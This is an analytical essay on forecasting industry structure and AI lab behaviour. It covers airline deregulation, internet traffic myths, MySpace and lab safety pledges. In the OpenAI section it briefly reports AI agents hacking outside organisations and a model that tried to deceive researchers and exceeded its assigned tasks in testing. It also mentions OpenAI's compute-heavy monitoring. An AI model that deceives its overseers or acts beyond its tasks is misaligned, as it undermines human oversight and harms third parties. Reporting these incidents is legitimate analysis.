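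An analyst who wants the chance that a lab will list its shares by March can therefore use such a system with some confidence, especially if she also checks the market price. For a forecast of the HHI of AI models in 2031, she has no market price to compare it with and no resolved questions of that length. Testing the systems on older industries won't easily fill the gap. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of the research, warns that models can't convincingly simulate ignorance of past events. It cites an experiment in which the Brier scores of models told to ignore what they had learned differed by 52% from those of models that had never learned it. A model asked to play an analyst in 1909 and forecast how many American carmakers would survive until 1927 would already have learned that the answer was 44.

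## Expert forecasts of industry structure that failed before AI

People who forecast industries at the time did not know the outcome, unlike an AI model that plays an analyst of the past. Some published their reasoning, so a later reader can look for the step that failed. The record for American airlines is unusually full because several of the forecasters also worked for the regulator and later wrote about the results.

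### The threat of entry

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes within the United States and controlled their fares. A law passed in October 1978 removed most of these controls. The obvious danger was monopoly, since many routes have too few passengers to support two airlines. At the start of 1980, 69% of the nonstop routes that the established carriers served had only one airline.

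In *The Contestability of Airline Markets During the Transition to Deregulation*, Bailey and Panzar (1981) argued that passengers had little to fear from a route served by only one airline. Elizabeth Bailey was a member of the Civil Aeronautics Board, John Panzar was an economist at Bell Laboratories, and both had helped to develop the theory of contestable markets. In their theory, if the only airline between two cities raised its fares well above its costs, a second airline would move a plane onto the route, undercut the first and take its passengers. If the first airline then cut its fares, the second would fly its plane on another route, having lost almost nothing. An airline that foresaw this would keep its fares close to cost from the start, so passengers would get competitive fares even from a monopolist.

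The argument works only if an entrant can get its money back when it leaves, and if passengers switch to it before the incumbent reacts. Bailey and Panzar focused on the first condition. An airline's biggest investment is its planes, which it can use anywhere, and cities pay for the runways.

Bailey and Panzar's test used a difference in fare limits. The Board let small "local service" airlines charge up to 30% above a standard fare, but let large airlines charge only about 5% above it. On routes of more than 600 miles where a local airline had a monopoly, 85% of fares were around the large airlines' ceiling, although the local airline could legally have charged far more. Bailey and Panzar inferred that the threat of a large airline entering had kept fares down. On routes of 201 to 400 miles, which needed smaller planes that the large airlines could not easily supply, local monopolists charged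 more than that ceiling 75% of the time.

Bailey and Panzar concluded that airline markets were "basically contestable", though they admitted that the evidence was scanty. They listed many of the obstacles that later mattered, but treated them as local imperfections. Airlines held long leases on airport gates and could refuse to sublet them, four busy airports rationed take-off slots, and no newcomer could match the connecting flights that Delta and Eastern ran through Atlanta.

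Their own figures on entry include 449 nonstop services that airlines added in the year to July 1979, but the airline had to open stations at both ends of the route in only nine of those cases. The total seemed to show how easily airlines could enter new routes. In hindsight, it reflected established airlines expanding into one another's markets, which is little evidence of how an airline without an existing network would fare.

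Graham and colleagues tested contestability theory on fares from late 1980 and early 1981 and found that, contrary to the theory, fares depended on how concentrated a market was. Hurdle, Johnson and colleagues (1989) also rejected the claim that every route was perfectly contestable. But their best model of fares counted potential entrants as well as actual competitors, as long as the potential entrants had no serious disadvantage of scale, so their results were consistent with a weaker version of the theory.

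By then the government had acted on the stronger version. Antitrust officials in the mid-1980s gave more credence to the view that potential competitors restrain prices as well as actual ones, according to *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014). The Department of Transportation approved every airline merger that came before it between 1984 and 1988, including that of Northwest and Republic, which competed directly at both of their main hubs. The average HHI of a route fell from about 5,500 in 1980 to 4,100 in 1986, then rose to about 4,600 by 2008–11. The forecast that monopoly would be harmless probably contributed to that rise, though nobody knows how much of it a stricter merger policy would have prevented.

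### Why small airlines didn't survive

Many supporters of airline deregulation also expected it to bring in many new carriers. Kleit's *Competition without Apology* calls deregulation a great success for consumers but says its proponents were wrong about this. Many of the new airlines failed or merged with larger rivals.

The expectation rested on studies from the 1960s and 1970s, which had found that small regional airlines often had lower unit costs than large ones such as United. If size brought no savings, airlines of every size could compete. But all these airlines had spent decades flying routes that the Board had chosen for them, mostly direct routes between two cities, so the studies measured whether size helped an airline that couldn't design its own network.

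Once airlines could choose their routes, they quickly rebuilt their networks around hubs, where passengers from many cities change planes. Borenstein and Rose call this perhaps the least expected result of deregulation. An airline with *n* spokes into one hub can sell tickets between

*n*(*n* + 1)/2

pairs of cities, counting trips that start or end at the hub. Ten spokes connect 55 pairs and twenty connect 210, so doubling the number of routes it flies nearly quadruples the number of trips it can sell. The old cost studies couldn't have found this advantage, because hardly any airline had been free to use it. It is an instance of the Lucas critique: the relationship between size and cost came from the old rules.

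*Confessions of an Airline Deregulator* (The American Prospect, 1992), by a former deregulator who later lost his money on his own airline, describes how incumbents used their size. World Airways could fly a DC-10 from Newark to Los Angeles for up to 20% less than American or United but still went out of business. Large airlines had software that tracked every seat on every flight and let them match a newcomer's fare on just enough seats.

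Suppose a newcomer sells 150 seats a day at $99 on a route where the incumbent flies 1,500 seats a day at $250. Matching the fare on every seat would cost the incumbent up to $226,500 a day, but matching it on 150 seats would cost at most $22,650, and less if some of those seats would have flown empty. At the same price, most passengers choose the airline they know, which may also give them frequent-flyer points. The incumbent can react before the newcomer has won any lasting customers, which violates the condition that Bailey and Panzar had passed over.

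### One forecaster's hits and misses

Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board when deregulation began, reviewed his own forecasts ten years later in *Surprises of Airline Deregulation* (Kahn, 1988). He accepted that he was wrong about hubs and had not expected so few new airlines to last. He had also dismissed the idea that airlines would rush into markets without regard to how many sellers each could support, but they did so for several years.

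His mistake about fares is more instructive because he had started from the right model. In 1978 he pointed out that an extra passenger in an empty seat costs an airline almost nothing, so airlines would go on charging different passengers different prices. After a year or two of seeing new carriers offer the same low fare to everyone, he dropped that argument and predicted in 1979 that much of this price discrimination would disappear. But by 1986, 90% of passengers flew on discount tickets, at an average of 61% below the full coach fare.

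Kahn also made a structural forecast that came true. While still on the Board, he wrote to his fellow members that price-cutting airlines such as World and Capitol would not survive if the government let the large airlines respond by cutting fares only on the routes that newcomers had entered. Most economists thought this tactic couldn't be profitable, because raising fares again would immediately attract new rivals. Kahn disagreed. The administration brought no predation cases, so the condition of his forecast was met, and almost all the newcomers had gone by 1988. He did better here than the theorists because he considered what the incumbents would do next as well as whether an entrant could buy a plane.

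Another forecast is better supported by independent evidence, though it was about how airlines would run their flights, not how many airlines there would be. Under regulation, airlines couldn't undercut one another's fares, so they competed by adding flights, and the average plane was at times less than half full. Deregulators expected airlines to fill more seats once they could compete on price, and Graham and colleagues essentially confirmed this from early data. Planes were more than 60% full by the mid-1980s and 83% full in 2011, although better booking software also helped.

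### Internet traffic that doubled every hundred days

In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. He took this as proof that demand for optical fibre in the United States would exceed supply within a few years, which would have made fibre owners rich.

In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days to a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998. The department attributed the estimate to the network operator UUNET and cited a paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET.

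Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T Labs, had tested the claim with simple arithmetic in *Internet growth*. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold each year and nearly 17-million-fold in six years. The US government funded and measured the internet's main long-distance network until the end of 1994, when it carried about 15 terabytes a month. At the claimed rate, each of 500 million users would have been using about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most users then had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and were typically online for less than an hour a day.

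Odlyzko estimated that internet traffic was actually growing about 100% a year. It had doubled every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996, and people kept repeating that figure after growth slowed. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year takes eleven years to grow that much. A company that built enough capacity for three years of demand at the popular rate had therefore built enough for more than a decade. In the slides for *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko said there was already a glut of fibre and forecast that customers would take a long time to absorb it.

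Jessica Yu, another member of the mailing list, objected (2010) that the original statement had described UUNET's own traffic over a limited period, and that nobody should assume an intent to mislead. She may be right about the wording, but UUNET couldn't have kept growing at that rate for long. If it had started with a tenth of all traffic and grown 12.5-fold a year while the total doubled each year, it would have carried more than 60% of all traffic after one year and several times the whole internet's traffic after two.

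The claim went uncorrected partly because little evidence was available to test it. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, notes that there were no real data after 1995, when the government-funded network closed. Even so, Odlyzko reports, based on replies he received, that veteran engineers at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false but didn't tell the public. Some were reluctant to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. Others found the claim useful when they asked for money, because people don't look closely at expansion plans when they think the internet is growing explosively. One network company, Genuity, kept quiet because admitting to slower growth might suggest that it was losing customers.

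AT&T's internet division had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko showed its managers and engineers that the true figure was about twofold, and many seemed disappointed. Their own traffic was growing fourfold, so their market share was doubling when they had thought it was shrinking, but a shrinking share had been a good argument for a bigger budget.

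The airline economists made mistakes, but they published their evidence, and others could test it within a few years. In this case, people inside the industry had an accurate estimate and reasons not to share it. A forecaster who polls experts on AI revenue or computing needs could run into the same problem if the experts' budgets depend on the answer.

### MySpace as a natural monopoly

John Barrett, research director at the consultancy Parks Associates, argued in TechNewsWorld's *MySpace Is a Natural Monopoly* that network effects would gather users on one social network, as they had gathered callers on one telephone network. The article draws on a survey from August 2006. Barrett thought several instant-messaging services had survived side by side because using two of them took little effort. He argued that joining a social network took more, because users had to write about themselves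 and build a list of friends.

Barrett's survey found that 70% of people on Yahoo's social network also used others, particularly MySpace, and that the same was true of Facebook and Friendster. Only MySpace had many users who used no other network. He concluded that its rivals would remain in niche markets.

In his February Guardian column *Will MySpace ever lose its monopoly?*, Keegan (2007) wrote that MySpace had more than 153 million users and had gained another 184,000 while he was writing. He noted that not all of them were active, and he attributed the claim of a monopoly partly to other people. He named Bebo and the Korean site Cyworld as possible challengers, but not Facebook. A few months later, MySpace's co-founder Chris DeWolfe told the BBC's Rory Cellan-Jones "We are clearly number one", just as Facebook was attracting attention by letting outside companies build applications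 for it.

In February 2010, Facebook was the second most visited website in the world and MySpace was the seventeenth. Barrett had correctly predicted that one general-purpose network would come to dominate, but he had expected it to be MySpace.

His survey couldn't support the conclusion he drew from it. If 70% of all social network users were on MySpace, then about 70% of any smaller network's users would be on MySpace too, even if people chose their networks at random. The overlap showed that MySpace was big, which he already knew. It also showed that many people were willing to keep two profiles, so a newcomer could win them without first persuading them to leave MySpace. A single survey can't show which way people are moving. Two surveys six months apart, asking which site people had used most that week, would have been better evidence about MySpace's future than any analogy with the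 telephone.

### What a collection of failures can't show

The best-known failed forecast in telecommunications is missing from these cases because the original is hard to pin down. According to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000, when the actual number was 109 million. According to the newsletter *So What?*, McKinsey made the forecast in the early 1980s, and the 900,000 phones were the total for the whole world. These accounts conflict, and without the report itself, nobody can check which market McKinsey meant, what price it assumed or how wide a range it gave. A forecast by the consultancy TFI is rarely retold, but anyone can check it against the outcome because TFI published its reasoning and its projected number of American subscribers for every year to 2015.

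Memorable failed forecasts keep circulating because people enjoy repeating them. Someone reposted Keegan's column online nineteen years after it was published, which is unlikely to happen to a column that expected several social networks to compete for a while. People also rarely repeat refusals to forecast. A post on Om Malik's blog, written when Yahoo and Google were trying to build social networks, argued that nobody could predict the next hit and that investors should wait for usage data. The advice was sensible, but it contained no forecast for people to mock or celebrate later.

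A collection like this therefore can't show how often experts are wrong. Suppose experts made 1,000 forecasts of industry structure in some period. A writer looking for six good examples of failure would find them whether 100 or 600 of the forecasts had failed, and the collection could look the same in either case. Tetlock's study, by contrast, scored every prediction its experts made, including the unremarkable ones.

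The share of airline deregulation forecasts judged correct can depend heavily on which ones are counted. The American Prospect lists six assumptions behind deregulation and counts only one as correct (17%). The list omits two correct forecasts, one about half-empty planes and Kahn's about World and Capitol. Including them raises the score to three out of eight (38%), and a supporter of deregulation could probably think of more. Kahn complained that opponents assembled "collages" of predictions that were individually accurate but added up to a caricature. He admitted that he would be tempted to choose his own evidence too.

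Forecasters can also generalize too far from a single case. MySpace lost its lead but Google kept its own, so MySpace's decline was a poor guide to leading internet companies in general. Keegan's column had remarked that changing search engines was easy, even for Google users, whereas leaving a social network meant losing one's friends. Of these two companies, the one whose customers could leave more easily did better, but two cases are also too few to support a general rule.

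Cases show that a particular mistake is possible, and sometimes exactly how it happened, which is enough to suggest what to check in a new forecast. Kahn's mistake about fares fits none of the types in the table, because he already had the right model and abandoned it because of early data.

| Type of error | Forecast | What happened | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong comparison | Size gives airlines no advantage, because small regulated airlines had low costs | Airlines built hubs, which favoured size | Did old rules prevent the behaviour that now matters? |
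| Right direction, wrong time | Fibre will run short because traffic doubles every three or four months | Traffic doubled about once a year, and there was a glut | How many years would the forecast take at half the growth rate? |
| Right trend, wrong firm | Social networking is a natural monopoly, so MySpace will keep it | One network came to dominate, and it was Facebook | Does the argument favour this firm, or any firm that gets ahead? |
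| Theory whose conditions did not hold | The threat of entry will keep monopoly fares near cost | Fares depended on how concentrated a market was | Can an entrant leave without loss, and how fast can the incumbent respond? |
| Unmodelled entrant | MySpace's likely challengers are sites such as Bebo and Cyworld | Facebook, which Keegan didn't name, overtook it | Which small firms are missing from the list, and how fast are they growing? |

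## Forecasting how AI companies behave

Alfred Kahn correctly forecast that the large airlines would respond to newcomers with selective fare cuts, a cheap tactic they could use every day. Forecasters have much less evidence about safety decisions at AI labs. A lab seldom has to decide whether to hold back a finished model, and when it does, it decides in private while watching its rivals.

### Why a trend is easier

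Total revenue is the sum of millions of separate choices, so the unusual ones mostly cancel out, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and one company's unusual choice can noticeably change the overall result. If 400 companies each independently have an even chance of keeping a promise, the share that keep it will typically be within 2.5 percentage points of 50%. With four companies, the typical gap is 25 points, and there is a one-in-eight chance that they all keep it or all break it. A forecast can therefore be far off even when the forecaster knows the odds exactly.

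Outsiders also see little of what AI companies discuss internally. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, recalls that staff could read early discussion of a looser safety policy from January 2025, thirteen months before Anthropic published the policy. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Then there are the rivals. Suppose a lab gains 1 if it and its main competitor both pause, loses 4 if it pauses alone, and gets 0 if it carries on (the numbers are invented). If it thinks the competitor will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth

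*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. Two labs in this position could both pause or both carry on, depending on what each expects of the other. A forecaster who publishes a 30% chance of a pause gives both of them a reason to carry on, and then looks accurate. A widely believed forecast of 90% might have come true as well.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, rejects this picture. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and finds it implausible that the rest of the industry would match a slowdown. If he is right, *p* is close to zero whatever anyone publishes. Forecasts can still affect how companies behave in another way, because a company that knows people expect it to break a promise may take more care to keep it, or may stop making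 promises.

### What voluntary promises have achieved

The most studied case of industry self-regulation is Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical manufacturers adopted in the late 1980s, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance, but in the early years they faced no real penalty for failing to. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) allowed for the possibility that companies with particular problems were more likely to join. It estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members.

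This programme suggests that a promise nobody enforces should hardly raise a forecaster's estimate of good behaviour, and that joining may even help a company hide bad behaviour. But one programme in one industry isn't enough to give a base rate for AI labs.

AI companies have a short record of their own. Sixteen of them signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 and 2024, and EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* summarises an August 2025 study that graded their compliance. The average score was 53%. The first seven signatories, which included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. On protecting model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

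The study graded what companies had disclosed, so a lab with excellent security would score badly if it had published nothing about it. For the same reason, the 53% average is not the probability that a company keeps a promise. The differences in scores are more useful than the average. The early signatories did better, and every company found some promises easier to keep than others.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

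In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop developing more powerful models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place first. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, doubted it and opened a play-money market on the question. Traders on Manifold's *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them...* put the chance of a pause of at least a month at 21% in February 2025 and 11% by October.

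On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy without the pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. The company kept the safeguards already in force and promised regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

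The traders were right about their question, and a forecast of 11% earns a Brier score of 0.01. But the market's rules counted two very different outcomes as "no", replacing the commitments with weaker ones and meeting every safeguard on time. As a rough calculation that separates the two, suppose there was a 40% chance that Anthropic's models would advance faster than its safeguards, and a 25% chance that the company would then pause instead of changing the rules. That gives a 10% chance of a pause, close to the market's figure, and a 30% chance that Anthropic would change or sidestep the pledge.

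There was public evidence for the larger figure. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how an escape clause changed between versions of the policy. In 2023, it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Starting with the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its requirements if any other developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. A forecaster who read both versions would have noticed that the clause was getting broader.

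Many people said afterwards that they had expected this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the labs, said he had been right to call the policy empty, but a dated, written version of that forecast is hard to find. Williams and Freund also wrote after the change that they had thought a pause unlikely. They may all be telling the truth, but nobody can score a forecast announced only after the event.

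#### What the insiders knew

Employees had better information than the traders but gave outsiders conflicting accounts of the policy. Hubinger insisted in 2023 that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Habryka says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky had long treated it as a first draft, and writes that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. Someone who asked only one insider would have got a confident answer that depended on whom they asked.

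They also had reasons to lean one way. Habryka argues that the strict reading gave employees social permission to work at a company in the AI race, and that those employees now own shares worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Thomas, who still works there, concedes that staff, himself included, showed poor judgement in presenting the commitments as more ironclad than they were. An admission like that deserves more weight than the earlier assurances, because it costs the speaker something. (Conflicts reached the market too. Habryka and Hubinger were to agree on the outcome between them, and Karnofsky was on the list of people who would settle a dispute.)

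According to thezvi, the board approved the change only shortly before the announcement, so even an employee reading drafts in 2025 could know what colleagues wanted but not what the company would do.

### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI had seemed the less likely of the two to restrain itself. In April 2025, it added a clause to its safety framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). A forecaster who relied on that clause and on commercial incentives would have expected looser standards.

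In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a pause with rival labs. On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks in testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the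 Associated Press that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, though it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

The nearest public forecasts had asked about something broader than one model:

- On Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing...*, 81 forecasters gave a 4% chance that one of the three would pause all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. That looks right. OpenAI's slowdown came eight months after the deadline and covered only some of its runs.
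- On Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development...*, the price implied a 25% chance by the end of 2026. OpenAI's August announcement seems to qualify, provided that a private company's valuation counts as its market capitalisation. The Brier score would then be 0.56, but only three people had traded, so the price says little about what forecasters in general believed.

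Both questions were about dramatic announcements, but labs ordinarily show restraint by holding back one model among many. Even if any given release is unlikely to be held back, it becomes likely over a year that some release will be. Suppose a lab plans twelve releases a year and each has a 3% chance of failing a safety review (again, invented numbers). The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. Across four such labs it is about 77%, if the failures are independent. "Will some lab shelve some model for safety reasons?" therefore warranted a much higher probability than "Will OpenAI pause?"

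The August announcement was the best evidence for what happened in September because it described sacrifices OpenAI was already making, whereas Anthropic's pledge had described one it might make someday. OpenAI also had incentives to slow down. TechSpot noted that it did so just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier because it was short of computing power, which probably made a delay easier to accept. And critics quoted in Allyn (2026), *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, argued that a slowdown among the largest labs could consolidate their power. Forecasters can use such incentives to explain almost any decision, so it helps to write down before the event which incentive they expect to prevail.

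### Moonshot trains a weaker hacker

In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it made the model's weights public the next month. It had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

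Nobody seems to have published a forecast that a lab would weaken its own model. The State of AI Report correctly predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would top a major leaderboard, which Moonshot's Kimi K3 did, but none of its ten predictions that year concerned a lab weakening its model. Kaplan's remark about competitors was also a kind of forecast. Moonshot's decision to weaken its model counts only slightly against it, since a lab that more than doubles its model's hacking score is still advancing rapidly.

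The State of AI Report's older predictions about company conduct did well when companies faced outside pressure. The editors correctly predicted that labs would change how they collect data once lawsuits neared trial, and that a large content site would sell training material to an AI company. Their 2019 prediction that a major AI company would substantially change its governance was wrong, and there was no similar pressure for that change. These three predictions were picked out after the fact and prove nothing, but they are a reason to ask who can put pressure on a lab, and when.

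### Would labs admit to high risk?

OpenAI rated the risk of its models from low to critical in four areas. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey for 2025, discussed above, also estimated the chance that each rating would rise during the year. Epoch AI published the median estimates.

| Risk area | Rise asked about | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
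| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | – |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The fourth question failed because of a problem specific to forecasting company conduct. The company controlled the measure that the question relied on, and it dropped part of that measure in April 2025.

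As with Cybench scores, respondents expected labs to avoid reporting a dangerous biological capability because it would attract scrutiny, and this affected their forecasts of the biological rating. Epoch AI thinks this reasoning explains only a small part of their error, because the same motive would have held down every other rating. Their larger mistake was about the technology, since they didn't expect models to give much help to people with only basic training in biology.

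Writing the forecast as a product separates the two beliefs:

chance of a high rating = chance that the model is capable enough × chance that the lab then reports it

A respondent who put these at 50% and 60% would get the median answer of 30%. Even if the lab were certain to report, the answer would be only 50%.

OpenAI and Anthropic added protections to their models before they were sure the models were dangerous. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes OpenAI doing so for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 because it couldn't rule out that they would help someone make a biological weapon, which is a much lower bar than showing that they would. Anthropic had done the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and Karnofsky writes that nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Forecasters who asked whether a model would be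 dangerous and whether the lab would admit it were therefore asking the wrong question.

Other forecasters were also unsure, or disagreed over a question's wording. In July 2025 nine people on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI...* (2024) gave a 40% chance of a high rating for these weapons. Traders on Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3...* had put the chance at 72% in April. ASL-3 was Anthropic's label for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. When Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, the market's creator planned to resolve it "yes", but a trader objected that the company had carefully avoided saying the model was ASL-3.

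The respondents' theory of motives may still hold where safeguards are more burdensome. Williams and Freund point out that, under Anthropic's old policy, declaring the next threshold crossed would have triggered very expensive measures or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic rewrote the policy instead. OpenAI, however, said in August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and this disrupted its work, since many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met stricter security rules. That came after a public incident, when staying silent would also have harmed the company.

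### What a fair reference class would contain

Yudkowsky's own base rate was that, as far as he could recall, AI companies had reneged every time they promised to do something expensive and safe later. He allowed one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to get an ethics board from Google, though Yudkowsky says Google then didn't honour that commitment.

The class is well chosen because it consists of promises about the future that are burdensome to keep. But he compiled it from memory, and kept promises get less news coverage, so he probably missed some. Anthropic's 2023 policy also required stricter protections for ASL-3 models. The company put them in place in May 2025, which Karnofsky says took a great deal of work across many departments. That requirement belongs in the class as much as the pledge to pause does.

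For a fair count, a forecaster would work from documents of the time, as with the early market leaders. The count would include promises from other industries that share the features likely to matter: the company made the promise voluntarily, keeping it means losing sales or time, the loss comes later, rivals haven't made the same promise, and the company can rewrite the promise itself. Promises to publish something belong in a separate class, because they are easy to keep and anyone can check them.

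The hardest part of forecasting whether AI companies will keep their promises is deciding what counts as kept. Suppose companies made 40 promises. They kept 10 when doing so required a sacrifice, broke 6, and withdrew 4 before they had to make one. The other 20 have never been tested.

| How the forecaster counts | Kept | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every promise not broken or withdrawn counts as kept | 30 of 40 | 75% |
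| Only promises that faced a test | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| Promises that faced a test, plus those withdrawn beforehand | 10 of 20 | 50% |

A company's own summary would tend towards the top row. Someone who wants to know whether a promise will restrain a lab when it matters needs the bottom row, because Anthropic's pledge would not appear in the middle row.

A company's promises also become less reliable guides to its behavior as they age, because the company may revise them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page lists version 1.0 in September 2023, three more versions before 3.0 in February 2026, and version 3.3 by the end of May. The four revisions in the first 29 months imply about an 80% chance of at least one in any given year. Most revisions are minor, but a three-year forecast based on today's wording assumes that the wording won't change.

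Some of Anthropic's newer promises are easier to forecast than others. The company has said it will publish a risk report every three to six months. This takes little effort, has a deadline and is easy to check, so a forecaster could reasonably put the chance of the next report arriving on time near 90%. Anthropic has also said it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards where those are more effective and cost about the same. The company would judge both the effectiveness and the cost, so a forecaster would need to write down what would count as breaking this promise before giving it a probability.

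## Forecasting regulation and government action

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause by publishing a new document. Governments usually take longer and leave more evidence, because a law has drafts, votes and published dates that forecasters can compare with those of earlier laws. But some government actions need only one official's signature, and past cases are much less useful for predicting those. Forecasters rely heavily on analogies for both kinds of action, and so do the officials they are trying to predict.

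### Munich and Vietnam

While deciding whether to send large forces to Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson wrote himself a note: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." At Munich in 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, accepted Hitler's demand for part of Czechoslovakia, and within a year Europe was at war. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) explains that a leader can draw several conclusions from one such comparison, including how high the stakes are, whether fighting is right, what to do, and how likely it is to work. The last conclusion is the shakiest because it assumes that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler, which nobody can check.

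Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues from interviews and declassified documents that such comparisons shaped American decisions in Vietnam, rather than only helping leaders sell decisions they had already made. He argues that three analogies can account for those decisions: Munich, the Korean War, and Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 defeat that ended French rule. Johnson's note supports this because he had nobody else to persuade, though he may still have chosen the comparison that suited him.

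If Khong is right, even a bad analogy can help predict what a leader will do. To forecast Johnson's decision, it would have been more useful to know which war he had in mind than whether Vietnam resembled it.

Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, did examine the analogy with France's defeat in Vietnam. In *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*, Bundy (1965) described France as an unstable colonial power, divided at home and worn down by seven years of war. By contrast, 62% of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of Vietnam. Bundy concluded that the similarities were superficial.

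Bundy's facts were mostly sound, but nearly all the differences he relied on could change, and public support did change. In his memo, he counted 320,000 American and South Vietnamese troops against at most 194,000 Viet Cong, a better ratio than France's 470,000 against 350,000. He also mentioned more than 300,000 North Vietnamese regulars "in the background". If they are included, the American side was outnumbered by about three to two. Bundy also never listed the similarities he dismissed, such as a weak government in Saigon that, by his own account, would quickly fall without foreign support.

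### Listing likenesses and differences

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard how to use history, published a procedure for avoiding such mistakes.

1. Separate what is known from what is unclear and what people are only presuming.
2. For each past case that comes to mind, list the likenesses and the differences.
3. Trace how the present issue arose.
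4. Set out the options, and test again the presumptions behind each.

The website The Good Men Project describes the steps as a way to slow down thinking and check for biases. Unlike structured analogies, they don't produce a forecast, so a forecaster has to add the odds. Neustadt and May thought officials should do that too. In March 1976, with the deadly influenza of 1918 in mind, American health experts met to decide on vaccination against swine flu, though no epidemic followed. They never publicly stated how likely an epidemic was. Neustadt and May considered this a major mistake because having to give odds exposes the weak points in an argument.

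### Nuclear arms control as a model

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that academics, technology executives and the UN Secretary-General have all compared AI with nuclear technology. A forecaster might use this comparison to predict whether a treaty that lets inspectors check how companies in the United States and China train frontier models will be in force by the end of 2031.

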